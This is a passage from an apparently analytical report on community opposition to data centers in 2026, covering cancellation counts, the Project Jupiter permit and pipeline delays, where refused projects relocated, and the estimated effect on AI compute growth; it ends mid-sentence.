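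An analyst who worked on a July 2026 forecast told Inside Climate News that public opposition was a factor but not yet a major one, with 20 data centers canceled that year and many more moving forward. If Heatmap's count of 20 by the end of March was right, that number was already out of date. The forecasting team was more concerned that most new capacity was at an early stage and that many of the companies behind it had never built a data center.

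### Was half of 2026's capacity late?

A separate and much larger estimate entered the debate in early 2026. The data firm Sightline Climate calculated that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The estimate is often given as 30 to 50%. Sightline found about 5 GW under construction and up to 11 GW that developers had announced for 2026 but showed no sign of building. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so the 11 GW would have to be built unusually fast to open on time.

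Axios listed community resistance as one cause of delay, alongside limited power and shortages of grid equipment, but Sightline was not measuring opposition. Its database contained only nine canceled projects. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were also late, before most of the local moratoriums existed.

The estimate changed as other outlets repeated it. On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in a story about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Within days, several technology sites reported that half of the country's planned data centers were delayed or canceled. In July, the energy research firm Currence gave the same estimate as before, that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would be late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Currence also reported 5 GW under construction and 11 GW not started. Both numbers should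 have changed after five months of building, so Currence probably reused the earlier data, and its report is not independent support for the estimate.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied to these claims in June. Over the previous six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build for themselves and by less than 5% for colocation sites, which other companies build and rent out. If half of the year's capacity had been unexpectedly delayed, both forecasts should have fallen sharply.

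They argue that Sightline's list leaves out too many projects and includes too many speculative ones. Their satellite images show that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. A list that omits much of the real construction but includes every well-publicized announcement will make delays look far more common than they are.

Estimates can overstate delayed capacity if they count a campus's full planned capacity as due when only its first phase is scheduled to open. Cloudburst planned a 1.2 GW campus near San Marcos, Texas, and intended to open only 50 MW in 2026, but some public estimates counted the full 1.2 GW as due that year. When the first phase falls behind, the delayed capacity in those estimates is 24 times the real amount. Another developer announced a 5 GW "Data City" with 300 MW to open in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no sign of construction, and little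 on the company's website except a contact button. They had never expected either full campus to open in 2026, so the missed dates did not change their forecast.

SemiAnalysis sells competing forecasts, so it benefits when free estimates look unreliable. Its satellite counts and project files are mostly behind a paywall, which makes the 1% and 5% figures hard to check. A small net change can also hide larger delays at some sites if others moved ahead of schedule. Still, its explanation of the disagreement is convincing. Half of all announced capacity can miss its date without the total falling far below what experienced forecasters expected.

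The reply is weaker as evidence about opposition because it covers sites due by the end of 2026, almost all of which had local approval before the backlash became strong. Knuhtsen and colleagues also wrote it before New York's pause in July, the Texas audit of grid connections in August and the wave of cancellations in the third quarter.

### Canceled requests and "stranded" gigawatts

The queue for grid connections in Texas holds about 99 GW of requests, even without the 311 GW that Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss as phantom. That is more than the Texas grid has ever supplied at once, so developers are unlikely to build even these projects soon. Across the country, requests from large users rose from about 500 GW in December 2025 to more than 1,000 GW by June.

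Texas has tried to discourage grid-connection requests that nobody intends to pursue. Senate Bill 6 requires a developer to document that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and accept that the grid operator may cut its power in an emergency. Speculative filings slowed afterward. A request dropped because of the fee counts as canceled capacity on paper, even though the state has lost no data center.

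Canceling an early-stage project also leaves the supply of equipment unchanged. Makers of large transformers and other electrical gear have enough orders to fill the next three or four years, and most canceled projects had never ordered any equipment. When a developer does cancel an order, the equipment goes to the next buyer. As long as equipment is the main limit on construction, a local refusal may change who builds without reducing how much gets built that year.

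The investment research firm Bernstein gives the highest estimate of capacity held up specifically by opposition. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Bernstein classed 38 GW as "stranded" by community opposition, zoning disputes and regulatory resistance, up from about 26 GW a year earlier. This second-hand account is inconsistent, describing the 38 GW as North American but also as 11% of a 338 GW global pipeline. If the percentage is right, some of the stranded capacity may be outside North America.

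The article's comparison with existing data centers is also unreliable. It claims that opponents have frozen 2.5 times the combined capacity of all data centers operating in the United States, and it puts that operating capacity at 15 GW. But American data centers already used an average of 20 GW in 2023, so their capacity must be considerably larger. The article's figure of $380 billion in frozen investment is its own estimate, which assumes a cost of $10 million per megawatt.

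As the article acknowledges, Bernstein's figure does not separate permanently blocked projects from those that developers move elsewhere. "Stranded" capacity could also include projects that will resume when a moratorium expires. The 11% share is plausible compared with Heatmap's figures, but it measures how much of the pipeline has met opposition, and the amount of computing lost will be smaller.

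### Project Jupiter: a financed project that slipped

Opposition rarely delays a large project that already has money, land and a customer. One exception is Project Jupiter, Oracle's 2.45 GW campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where Oracle plans to run AI systems for OpenAI. The campus has slightly more capacity than the 2.3 GW that, according to Tom's Hardware, local moratoriums had delayed nationwide.

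The campus will generate its own electricity from natural gas, so it needs an air permit for the power plant and a pipeline to deliver the gas. The permit and the pipeline were delayed for different reasons.

| Date | Air permit | Gas pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | – | Contract sets a starting date of August 15, 2026 |
| November–December 2025 | Developer applies to build two gas plants; state finds that both could exceed the proposed limits | – |
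| January 2026 | State accepts the applications as complete | Pipeline company asks federal regulators for fast approval |
| March 2026 | State orders a hearing and moves its deadline from April 22 to July 21 | State land commissioner refuses the route |
| April 2026 | Oracle drops the turbines and applies to use fuel cells | Federal staff object that a historic-preservation approval is missing |
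| May 2026 | – | Federal regulators open a full review |
| July 2026 | State sets a new hearing date of September 14 | Land commissioner refuses the route again |
| August 2026 | – | Starting date moves to February 1, 2027 |
| September 2026 | State supreme court lets the case resume after a halt | – |
| October 2026 | Timetable for a decision still in dispute | Oracle considers bringing in gas by truck |

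The developer created the first problem with the air permit by proposing limits for its two gas plants just below the threshold for a stricter review. State engineers questioned those limits in December, three months before officials cited public comments as a reason for a hearing. The developer also had not settled on its equipment, listing 34 turbines of two different makes for one plant "depending on availability for purchase."

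The two turbine plants would have been allowed to emit a total of about 499 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while the fuel cells that Oracle chose instead were expected to emit about 37. But the switch meant Oracle had to start a new application. According to Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, the company changed the design again in October in response to questions from the state and comments from the public, and this change would reduce the plant's permitted emissions by another 35%.

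Legal challenges then held up the new application. In July, Bowling reported that environmental lawyers thought the schedule was rushed (*Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*, 2026). The state supreme court later halted the case, and at the start of September it refused to let even part of it resume (Bowling, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*, 2026). About two weeks later, the court rejected two challenges to the project and allowed permitting to continue (KSFR, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*, 2026).

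By mid-October, crews were working on the campus but had not started the power plant because the state had not yet decided on the permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). At the end of the month, neither the state environment department nor the hearing officer would commit to a timetable, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026).

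The pipeline would have been late even without the objections to the air permit. Its route crosses state trust land, and the elected land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused access in March and again in July. She cited low revenue for the state and environmental harm in the second refusal, according to *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D'Ammassa, 2026). She also objected to the project's water use and its contribution to climate change, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026).

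Many residents raise the same objections, but she made the decision under her authority over state land. The federal delay arose because the pipeline company had requested fast-track approval without clearance from the state's historic preservation office. Federal staff protested, and the company lost the fast-track option when it failed to resolve the protest within 30 days. Environmental groups had also intervened, but the missing clearance would have been a problem even without them.

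Oracle may be able to avoid waiting for the pipeline by paying more for gas delivered by truck. It already trucks compressed gas to a data center outside Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that Oracle was considering the same arrangement in New Mexico. Trucks could probably supply only the first part of the campus, since the pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day, about 0.4% of the gas produced in the 48 contiguous states. Oracle would still need the air permit before it could use any of that gas in its fuel cells.

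The length of the delay is uncertain. The pipeline's official date has moved by less than six months. Knuhtsen and colleagues gave a date of 2029, about two years after Oracle's target, but they did so before news of the trucking plan. Organized opposition clearly contributed to the delay through the public comments and, most likely, the court cases. It doesn't account for the whole two years, because the developer's permit strategy, the land commissioner's refusals and the missing federal paperwork also caused delays.

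### When would the refusals of 2026 show up?

New York's pause delayed nearly 1 GW of capacity. Even if all of it had been due in 2027, it would be no more than 2% of the total that year under one forecast, in which the industry adds more than 50 GW. The industry would have to grow extremely quickly to reach 50 GW. Sightline counted slightly less than 6 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2025, though its list is probably incomplete. If the industry added only 20 GW in 2027, the delayed capacity would be about 5% of the total.

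Sightline expected 2026 to be another record year for new data centers. A record would show that opposition had not stopped the projects already under construction, but not whether the refusals and moratoriums of 2026 had worked. Construction takes 12 to 18 months, so a data center that opens in December 2026 broke ground between June and December 2025. Its developer usually needed zoning approval well before that, when far fewer communities were organized against data centers.

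A refusal has no visible effect on capacity until the date the data center would have opened. Suppose a county refuses a rezoning in July 2026. If the county had approved it, the developer might have spent another year on site plans, permits and a power contract, then 12 to 18 months on construction. The data center would have opened between July 2028 and January 2029, so the refusal could not reduce the number of completions before July 2028.

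## Where did refused projects go?

Companies that lose a site usually keep building nearby, but only some of that construction replaces what they lost. Tucson refused Project Blue in 2025, and the developer is now building it on the same land under county rules. A developer that gave up a site west of Phoenix secured another within months. Google and Microsoft have large campuses near the sites they abandoned, but they were already pursuing those campuses when they withdrew.

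### How to recognize displacement

A refusal displaces a project if the same developer or tenant then builds similar capacity somewhere else. The new site's size and opening date show how much capacity the company replaced and how long that took. The new site is not a replacement if the company would have built it anyway, for example because it had already planned to build at both sites.

A refusal can reduce the supply of computing even when the developer builds elsewhere. Suppose a county refuses a 1 GW campus due to open in 2028, and the developer opens a 0.8 GW campus elsewhere in the country in 2029. The country has 1 GW less capacity for a year and 0.2 GW less after that. The second site may also cost more to power or cool.

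The table lists four of the best-documented cases.

| Site refused or abandoned | What the company pursued next | Size | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Blue, Tucson (August 2025) | The same land, outside the city | Up to 286 MW | First phase by the end of 2028 |
| Microsoft, Caledonia, Wisconsin (October 2025) | Expansion in Mount Pleasant, in the same county | About 2 GW across all its campuses there | First data center open since June 2026; second due in 2028 |
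| Google, Indianapolis (September 2025) | Morgan County, southwest of the city | Up to six data center buildings | First buildings around 2028 |
| Tract, west of Phoenix (spring 2024) | Buckeye, in the same area | Up to 1.8 GW | – |

### Project Blue: the same land under a different government

Tucson could deny Project Blue city water but could not block the sale of its site. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, agreed in June 2025 to buy 290 acres from Pima County, whose supervisors also approved the rezoning. Beale wanted Tucson to annex the land so that the city could supply cooling water. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Beale planned to use drinking-quality water for two years and then reclaimed water from an 18-mile pipeline built at its own expense. On August 6, the city council voted unanimously against annexation, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project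 Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025).

That vote did not cancel the county's rezoning or land sale. The sale was conditional on annexation, but Beale said that it alone could waive this condition, and it did. Beale then switched to closed-loop air cooling, which does not need city water. In December the state's utility regulator approved the project's power contract 4–1, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Matt Heinz, a county supervisor who supported the project, said that by then only evidence of crime or fraud could justify stopping the sale.

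The new design leaves less power for computing. Beale Infrastructure says the contract still provides up to 286 MW, but acknowledged that more of it would go to cooling. If the ratio of total energy to computing energy rose from 1.2 to 1.3, for example, the power for computing would fall by about 8%, from about 238 MW to 220 MW.

Beale also lost its expected tenant, Amazon, which withdrew after the change in cooling. Beale was reportedly talking to Meta. In December 2025, Beale planned to start operating in 2027. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that a year later, Beale expected to finish the first phase by the end of 2028. The redesign and the search for a tenant may explain part of this delay of at least a year, but data centers often open late for other reasons.

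The refusal saved water. The company that owns the project's wells may pump about 31 million gallons of groundwater a year, or 85,000 a day. An evaporative system running at 286 MW would use roughly 3.4 million gallons a day at the typical rate of 1.9 liters per kilowatt-hour. But after the vote, Beale Infrastructure (2025) canceled the promised investment in Tucson's reclaimed-water system.

Beale later offered to match all the project's electricity use with renewable energy and to spend $15 million on local programs. The county's administrator said the two sides had not agreed on how to develop, pay for or verify the renewable supply, according to AZBEX's *Project Blue developer plans green energy match*. Opponents therefore won some changes to the project without stopping it.

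### Microsoft in Wisconsin

Microsoft's withdrawal from Caledonia is harder to classify. The company wanted to rezone 244 acres of farmland, and the village's plan commission had approved the request. On October 8, 2025, six days before the village board was due to consider the rezoning, Microsoft dropped the site because of "community feedback", according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Citing Opposition, Microsoft Cancels Caledonia Data Center* (2025). It promised to look for another site with the village and Racine County, but Microsoft's *Village of Caledonia datacenter project overview* (2025) does not name one.

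Less than four months later, Mount Pleasant, a village in the same county, approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centers worth over $13 billion. This was probably not displacement. Microsoft had bought the land in 2024, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Mount Pleasant Approves Site Plans for 15 Microsoft Data Centers* (2026), so it would probably have built there even if Caledonia had approved its project.

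Microsoft could still fit some of Caledonia's capacity into Mount Pleasant by building more on the land it already owns. In October 2026, village planners approved a revised design for one of the new campuses, with seven data centers instead of nine but 5.8 million square feet of floor space, up from 5.2 million (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*). Microsoft said it made the changes to build faster and did not mention Caledonia. Floor space is also an imperfect guide to power, so the 12% increase is weak evidence that Microsoft is replacing Caledonia's capacity there.

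FOX6 News' *Mount Pleasant advances Microsoft expansion project with little opposition* reported that Mount Pleasant was an easier place to build because the village had already set the land aside for heavy industry and provided infrastructure. But residents there also opposed Microsoft, suing over noise in July 2026, a month after the company announced that its first data center in the village was operating.

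Microsoft's other nearby site, 240 acres in Kenosha, has also become contentious. *Kenosha Residents Seek Pause On Microsoft Data Center Plan* (Casey, 2026) reported that residents asked for a moratorium in August. One of their main complaints was secrecy, because the city had signed a confidentiality agreement with Microsoft in May 2024 that lasted until June 2026.

### Google and Tract

Google withdrew its 468-acre Indianapolis project on September 22, 2025. Two weeks later, the commissioners of Morgan County, southwest of the city, rezoned more than 500 acres of farmland for a data center, according to WRTV. Google soon confirmed that it was behind the plan. Construction began in 2026, according to the *Google* entry in the industry directory Baxtel.

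The timing suggests that Google was already pursuing both sites. WOWO's *Google Eyes Morgan County* reported that the county's plan commission had backed the rezoning before the public knew of Google's involvement. The land consisted of 18 parcels owned by 10 families, which a buyer could hardly have assembled and rezoned in two weeks. Google may have meant Morgan County as a backup, or may have wanted two campuses and ended up with one. It has since announced another Indiana site, in Michigan City, so losing the Indianapolis site did not end its expansion in the state.

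Morgan County also had opponents, who protested outside the county's justice complex, according to WFIU/WTIU News' *After months of mystery, Google confirmed as data center developer* (2025). The county's commissioners approved Google's project anyway. The county had kept the company's identity secret during the rezoning, a practice Indianapolis residents had complained about months earlier.

Tract is a stronger case of displacement. It withdrew its first project after planners in Goodyear and Buckeye objected, then worked with Buckeye officials to choose another site and bought 2,069 acres there in August 2024. Tract (2024) said the land could hold as many as 40 data centers. The city council unanimously approved an agreement that month and promised $50 million to reimburse Tract for public infrastructure, according to The Real Deal's *Tract buys 2100 acres near Phoenix for data centers*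 (2024).

Tract paid more than $136 million for its new site, which the previous owner had bought for $40 million in 2022, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Tract announces 1.8GW data center park in Phoenix, Arizona*. Some or all of that increase may reflect the general rise in demand for data center land, so it does not measure what the first refusal cost.

Tract also prepares land for other companies to build on. When it bought the Buckeye site, it was still working with the local utility on the power supply. The purchase shows how quickly a developer can replace a proposed site, but the site's 1.8 GW will not replace any lost computing until a buyer builds there.

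### The geography of cancellations

Most of the 25 cancellations that Heatmap counted in 2025 were in the PJM grid region, and none were in Texas. One explanation is that PJM includes Northern Virginia, where data centers were already concentrated and residents had organized early. Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so developers who build outside city limits often avoid the kind of vote that opponents won elsewhere.

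Developers also suffered defeats in Texas. By mid-May 2026, Gutierrez had recorded 11 stopped or stalled projects in Virginia, 7 in Indiana and 5 in Texas, together half of the 46 in the study. One of the Texas projects was the five-building campus in San Marcos, which was expected to need up to 2.5 times the city's peak power demand. The council's refusal could lead the developer to seek another site, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*.

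Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that in April 2026, two months after that refusal, the county approved a project near San Marcos worth more than $10 billion from another developer, Cloudburst. Cloudburst had broken ground the previous November, so its project did not replace the one the city refused. But the approval shows that local opposition had not closed the area to data centers.

A map of cancellations cannot show where the canceled projects went. Many more developers have applied to connect to the Texas grid, but most would have applied even without the refusals in Virginia, because Texas offered cheap land and the prospect of a faster connection. A better test would be to track each developer and its intended tenant after a refusal.

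Such a test would also correct some cancellation counts. Gutierrez includes Project Blue among the 46 stopped or stalled projects, although Beale is now building it. Gutierrez acknowledges that developers revised some projects, but anyone who treated all 46 as lost capacity would wrongly include Project Blue's 286 MW.

Where a refused project goes also affects electricity bills. If a developer moves a data center from Virginia to Ohio, the project's original neighbors may avoid the noise but not the higher capacity costs, because both states are in the PJM grid. Moving the project to Texas would take its demand out of PJM.

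### Why moving is easier before construction

Large developers often hold options on several sites and apply in more than one town. Beale's representatives told a Tucson councilwoman they had arrived with several sites already identified, including some on federal, state or county land, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue not dead yet, Tucson officials warn*. Beale also pursued a roughly 300-acre site in Marana, northwest of Tucson, where the planning commission unanimously recommended the rezoning, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

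At this stage, a refusal may cost the developer little more than an option payment, design work and lawyers' fees. A developer that withdraws before the vote also avoids giving opponents elsewhere a formal refusal to cite. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that developers then move to a friendlier jurisdiction, submit a different design, or choose old industrial or unincorporated land that needs fewer approvals. Knuhtsen and colleagues do not say how often the replacement project gets built.

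Some developers leave before applying. In Columbia County, Wisconsin, a company dropped a $10 billion proposal after the town's chair insisted on a public process (Kertscher 2026, *$10 Billion Data Center Proposal in Central Wisconsin Dropped*). A company with other sites available has little reason to go through months of hearings where it expects to lose.

Moving becomes much harder once the developer has a power agreement. A utility's study and contract cover a specific connection point, and the contract does not entitle the developer to the same power in another county. Where the wait for a new connection is long, giving up an agreement could delay a project more than fighting a lawsuit. Related Digital therefore had good reason to sue Saline Township instead of looking for another 1.4 GW site.

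Some projects depend on a particular power plant. Talen Energy wanted to expand data center development in Montour County, Pennsylvania, beyond Amazon's site near the Susquehanna nuclear plant. Data Center Frontier reported that the county refused the rezoning. Talen could look for other land near the plant, but moving farther away would lose the project's main advantage, its closeness to the plant.

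Water supplies and fiber-optic cables also make a project hard to move. A developer may need new water rights, a treatment plant or several separate fiber routes before it can use another site. Equipment is easier to move. A company can send transformers and generators to its next project if the specifications match, and the chips can go almost anywhere with enough power and cooling.

Staffing is usually a smaller obstacle because a data center has relatively few permanent employees. Construction requires far more people, but developers can bring workers from other states and house them near the site, as some have done in Abilene, Texas. This raises costs and may leave local residents with fewer of the promised jobs.

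### Does siting research support the relocation claim?

Daniel Aldrich, a political scientist at Northeastern University, argues that developers who meet organized resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." His statement appears in the university's *Economist Snapshot*, which supports it with counts of opposition groups and cancellations. These counts show that resistance has grown, but not where the developers went.

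Aldrich's view has a basis in his 2008 book *Site Fights*, which examined where governments put nuclear plants, dams and airports, mainly in Japan. The book found that governments tended to choose places where local civic groups were weak, because they expected less resistance there. If data center developers do the same, refusals will push projects toward communities less able to organize.

The comparison has limits, because a government that needs an airport may have only a few possible sites, while a data center developer can choose among many states. Data centers also have strict power and fiber requirements, which may matter more to developers than the strength of local groups. A private company can also abandon a project that no longer makes money.

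Singapore's moratorium on new data centers helped move construction abroad. The pause began in 2019, and Singapore started allowing a limited number of new data centers again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers expanded rapidly in the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Cheaper land and power also attracted them, so the pause does not explain all of the growth.

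Measuring the same effect in the United States would require a record of applications before and after each moratorium. A researcher could compare counties bordering one that adopted a moratorium with similar counties farther away. If applications rose faster in the bordering counties, some projects probably moved there. The comparison would miss projects that moved to another state, and bordering counties might adopt their own moratoriums before developers could apply.

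### Are friendly places running out?

Few local governments have paused or banned data centers. The highest recent count is nearly 500 communities, little more than 1% of the about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. Many of the others lack the land, power or fiber for a large data center, so the share of usable sites that has closed is probably higher.

The early moratoriums mostly affected places that developers did not need. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers and only early proposals, while Maine had less than 5 MW planned. But one of those counties, Putnam, borders Morgan County, where Google is building. Putnam's moratorium could limit where other companies can build if they want to share the area's new infrastructure.

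Some governments now close a site before a developer applies. New Brunswick, New Jersey, removed data centers from a redevelopment plan when a developer had only suggested building a small one, according to Data Center Frontier. Near Edwardsville, Illinois, opposition stalled Cloverleaf Infrastructure's plans while the company was still surveying sites. Such early objections particularly threaten developers who rely on having several options.

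Changes in state policy can affect many possible sites at once. Texas had been an obvious alternative for companies that met resistance in PJM, but its grid audit has slowed connections, and its governor-elect wants a moratorium. Even Governor Abbott called for an end to some data center tax breaks, according to Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026). Ending a tax break would be less restrictive than a moratorium because it makes a site more expensive without preventing construction.

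Other Southern states continue to attract very large projects. Meta is building a campus in northeastern Louisiana and has agreed to pay for new power plants to serve it. Google announced a $4 billion data center in West Memphis, Arkansas, in October 2025. Meta chose its Louisiana site in 2024, before opposition had spread across the country, so its project suggests that companies have other places to build but is weaker evidence that refusals sent them there.

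Developers are also still proposing new sites in southern Arizona. After Project Blue, the debate spread to Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County. Public records obtained by Ferguson (2026) for *What is Project Gravel?* show that Pima County staff spent months quietly reviewing a data center proposed for 160 acres near Sahuarita. SpaceX has proposed a $50 billion campus in rural Cochise County, and a hearing is due on December 9, 2026, according to *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center* (Migoya, 2026).

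These proposals suggest that a refusal in one city does not keep developers out of the rest of the region, but that residents elsewhere now learn of projects sooner. The number of places willing to host data centers will depend on how many of these proposals survive public debate. Developers may win over some reluctant towns by offering better terms.

### On-site power, federal land and moves abroad

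Generating power on site lets a developer consider places where the grid has no spare capacity. In February 2026, Arizona regulators unanimously approved a 700 MW gas plant for a data center complex west of Phoenix, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Vice Chair Walden Releases Statement on Project Baccara* (2026). The site is on a county island (unincorporated land surrounded by a city), and the county had already zoned it for heavy industry. The developer therefore avoided a city rezoning and a wait for grid power, both common obstacles.

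Project Jupiter's delays show, however, that a company can avoid the queue for a grid connection and still have to wait for an air permit and a pipeline. The best alternative sites for such projects have a gas supply and industrial zoning, and they are scarcer than empty land.

Building on federal land can remove much of a county's control over a data center, since local zoning generally cannot block a federal project there. In July 2025, the Department of Energy selected four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers. Private developers on federal land still need power and water, and may need state environmental permits. Federal land is therefore most useful to a company whose main obstacle is local zoning.

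Companies can also build abroad, especially for training, which doesn't have to happen near a model's users. But opposition has spread to many possible destinations. On November 6, 2026, more than 100 groups began two days of protests across 15 European countries, according to *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (Khanna, 2026). Residents have also objected in Chile, India and the suburbs of Tokyo.

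Johor and Batam, which gained from Singapore's pause, now face opposition too. Khanna expects the global buildout to continue, but more slowly and at greater cost. That seems plausible, although it is impossible to tell from protests alone how much construction will slow. In the United States, projects have often gone ahead despite determined local opposition.

### Who bears the burden when a project moves?

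If organized communities refuse data centers and others cannot, the noise and pollution may shift toward people with less political influence. Gutierrez found few poor communities among the successful opponents, which makes this concern reasonable. But the study did not trace where the stopped projects went, so it cannot show that developers moved them to poorer places.

A poor community can win a vote against a data center and still get it, as happened with Project Blue. The area around the project was the only one of the 46 in Gutierrez's study with a household income far below the national median, at less than $50,000. Residents persuaded the city council to refuse the project, but the county had already agreed to sell the land. The project stayed near the same neighborhoods, and the city lost most of its influence over the design.

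The other cases follow no simple pattern. Mount Pleasant's expansion uses land already set aside for industry, which may be a better location than Caledonia's farmland. Google's Morgan County campus will use farmland, as its Indianapolis project would have. Tract moved to a site the city preferred within the same metropolitan area. These moves shifted the burden to different neighbors, but the evidence does not show that those neighbors were poorer.

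Relocated projects can also end up in places with less water. In Georgia, developers often choose sites south of metropolitan Atlanta, where the state considers water resources too small to supply much to towns and industry, according to Rogers and colleagues. The report does not link these choices to refusals elsewhere. Air cooling could greatly reduce the risk to water supplies, but a small utility may lack the staff to check a developer's water forecast or negotiate a binding limit.

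Statewide minimum standards would help such communities most. If every county applied the same minimum limits on noise, water use and generator exhaust, a developer would gain less by moving to the county with the weakest rules. Companies could still choose a county with cheaper land or a better grid connection, but its residents would not have to campaign for basic protections.

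## Would fewer or later data centers slow AI itself?

If local opposition permanently stopped a tenth of the world's new AI computing capacity, total capacity would fall about six weeks behind its current path. The effect on what AI models can do would probably be smaller, because better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than extra compute has. Opposition could have a much larger effect if it delayed a very large training site or grew steadily for several years.

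### From a refused site to less AI

Rejecting a data center site slows AI only if it reduces the total power available for computing. With less power, companies can run fewer chips, which leaves less compute for training models and serving users. For AI to slow, that loss of compute must also make models worse or delay them. Companies can recover some of the loss at each step.

A 1 GW data center that uses a sixth of its electricity for cooling and other overhead has about 830 MW left for computing. That could run about 4,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, or nearly 290,000 accelerators at 72 per rack. If a county refuses the site while chips are scarcer than powered sites, the buyer will install the chips elsewhere and total compute will hardly change. If powered sites are scarcer, the chips sit in storage or the buyer orders fewer.

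Chips also improve while a developer waits. According to *AI data centers*, a collection of research by the group Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 40% more computing from each megawatt every year. A site that opens a year late can therefore open with better chips, although its owner still loses a year of use.

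A company that runs short of compute has to decide whether its researchers or its customers get less. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could not add servers as fast as demand grew, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

Companies can also serve more users with the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. With 10% less compute at the end of that year, capacity for agents would still have grown about 4.1-fold.

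### How long would the delay be?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The estimate counts chips when companies sell them, so a shortage of sites would not affect it until buyers cut their orders.

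Spending is also still rising. The credit-rating firm Moody's forecasts that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave will together invest about $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027 (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*). That is an increase of about 27%. For new computing capacity to keep growing 2.5 times a year on that budget, each dollar would have to buy about twice as much computing as it did the year before. Growth could therefore slow in 2027 even if every county approved every site.

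Suppose 10% of new capacity arrives 12 months late and the rest arrives on time. The average delay is 1.2 months, but total compute falls behind by slightly less because additions grow 2.5-fold each year. The late capacity arriving at any time was due a year earlier, when additions were 40% as large, so it replaces only 4 of the 10 percentage points that are delayed. Additions are therefore 94% of what they would have been, which puts them about 0.8 months behind.

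The table applies the same growth rate to larger losses.

| Effect on new capacity worldwide | How far total compute falls behind |
|---|---|
| 10% arrives 12 months late | 0.8 months |
| 10% is never built | 1.4 months |
| 25% is never built | 3.8 months |
| 50% is never built | 9 months |

A permanent loss of 10% is probably more than opposition has caused so far. Opponents may now be canceling 5 to 12% of planned American projects, but many of those would have failed anyway, and other countries are building data centers too.

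The table assumes that opposition removes the same share of new capacity every year. If that share grew, opposition would also lower the growth rate of additions. If additions doubled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, after three years they would be about half as large as they would otherwise have been, and the industry would need about another year to make up the difference.

The share could grow. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites one estimate that 41% of planned American capacity is in states that back a pause, and another that half of planned additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. Developers will still build much of that capacity.

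### Why one training site could matter more

An average delay of 1.2 months could include a delay of a full year for one company. Training a large model requires many thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they are close together. Epoch AI notes that a larger single site therefore makes it easier to train more capable models. Few people will notice if the delayed capacity consists of many small sites that serve users. But if a company planned to train its next model at a campus that is delayed, it has to wait, train a smaller model or divide the work among several sites.

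The largest sites also attract the most resistance. According to Lichtenberg, the investment bank Morgan Stanley expects opposition to grow faster than project size and advises developers to stay below regulatory thresholds where they can. The bank considers the colocation companies Equinix and Digital Realty less exposed because their facilities average roughly 5 to 10 MW.

But many leading models do not need the largest sites. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. xAI's Colossus 1 had that many chips in September 2024.

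The largest models may be an exception. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so Anthropic's biggest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

### Better algorithms still need compute

Kaplan writes that model capabilities have grown in recent years mainly because of algorithmic progress, which means finding ways to get better results from the same amount of compute. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are consistent because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

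A simple model gives a sense of how much a shortage would matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

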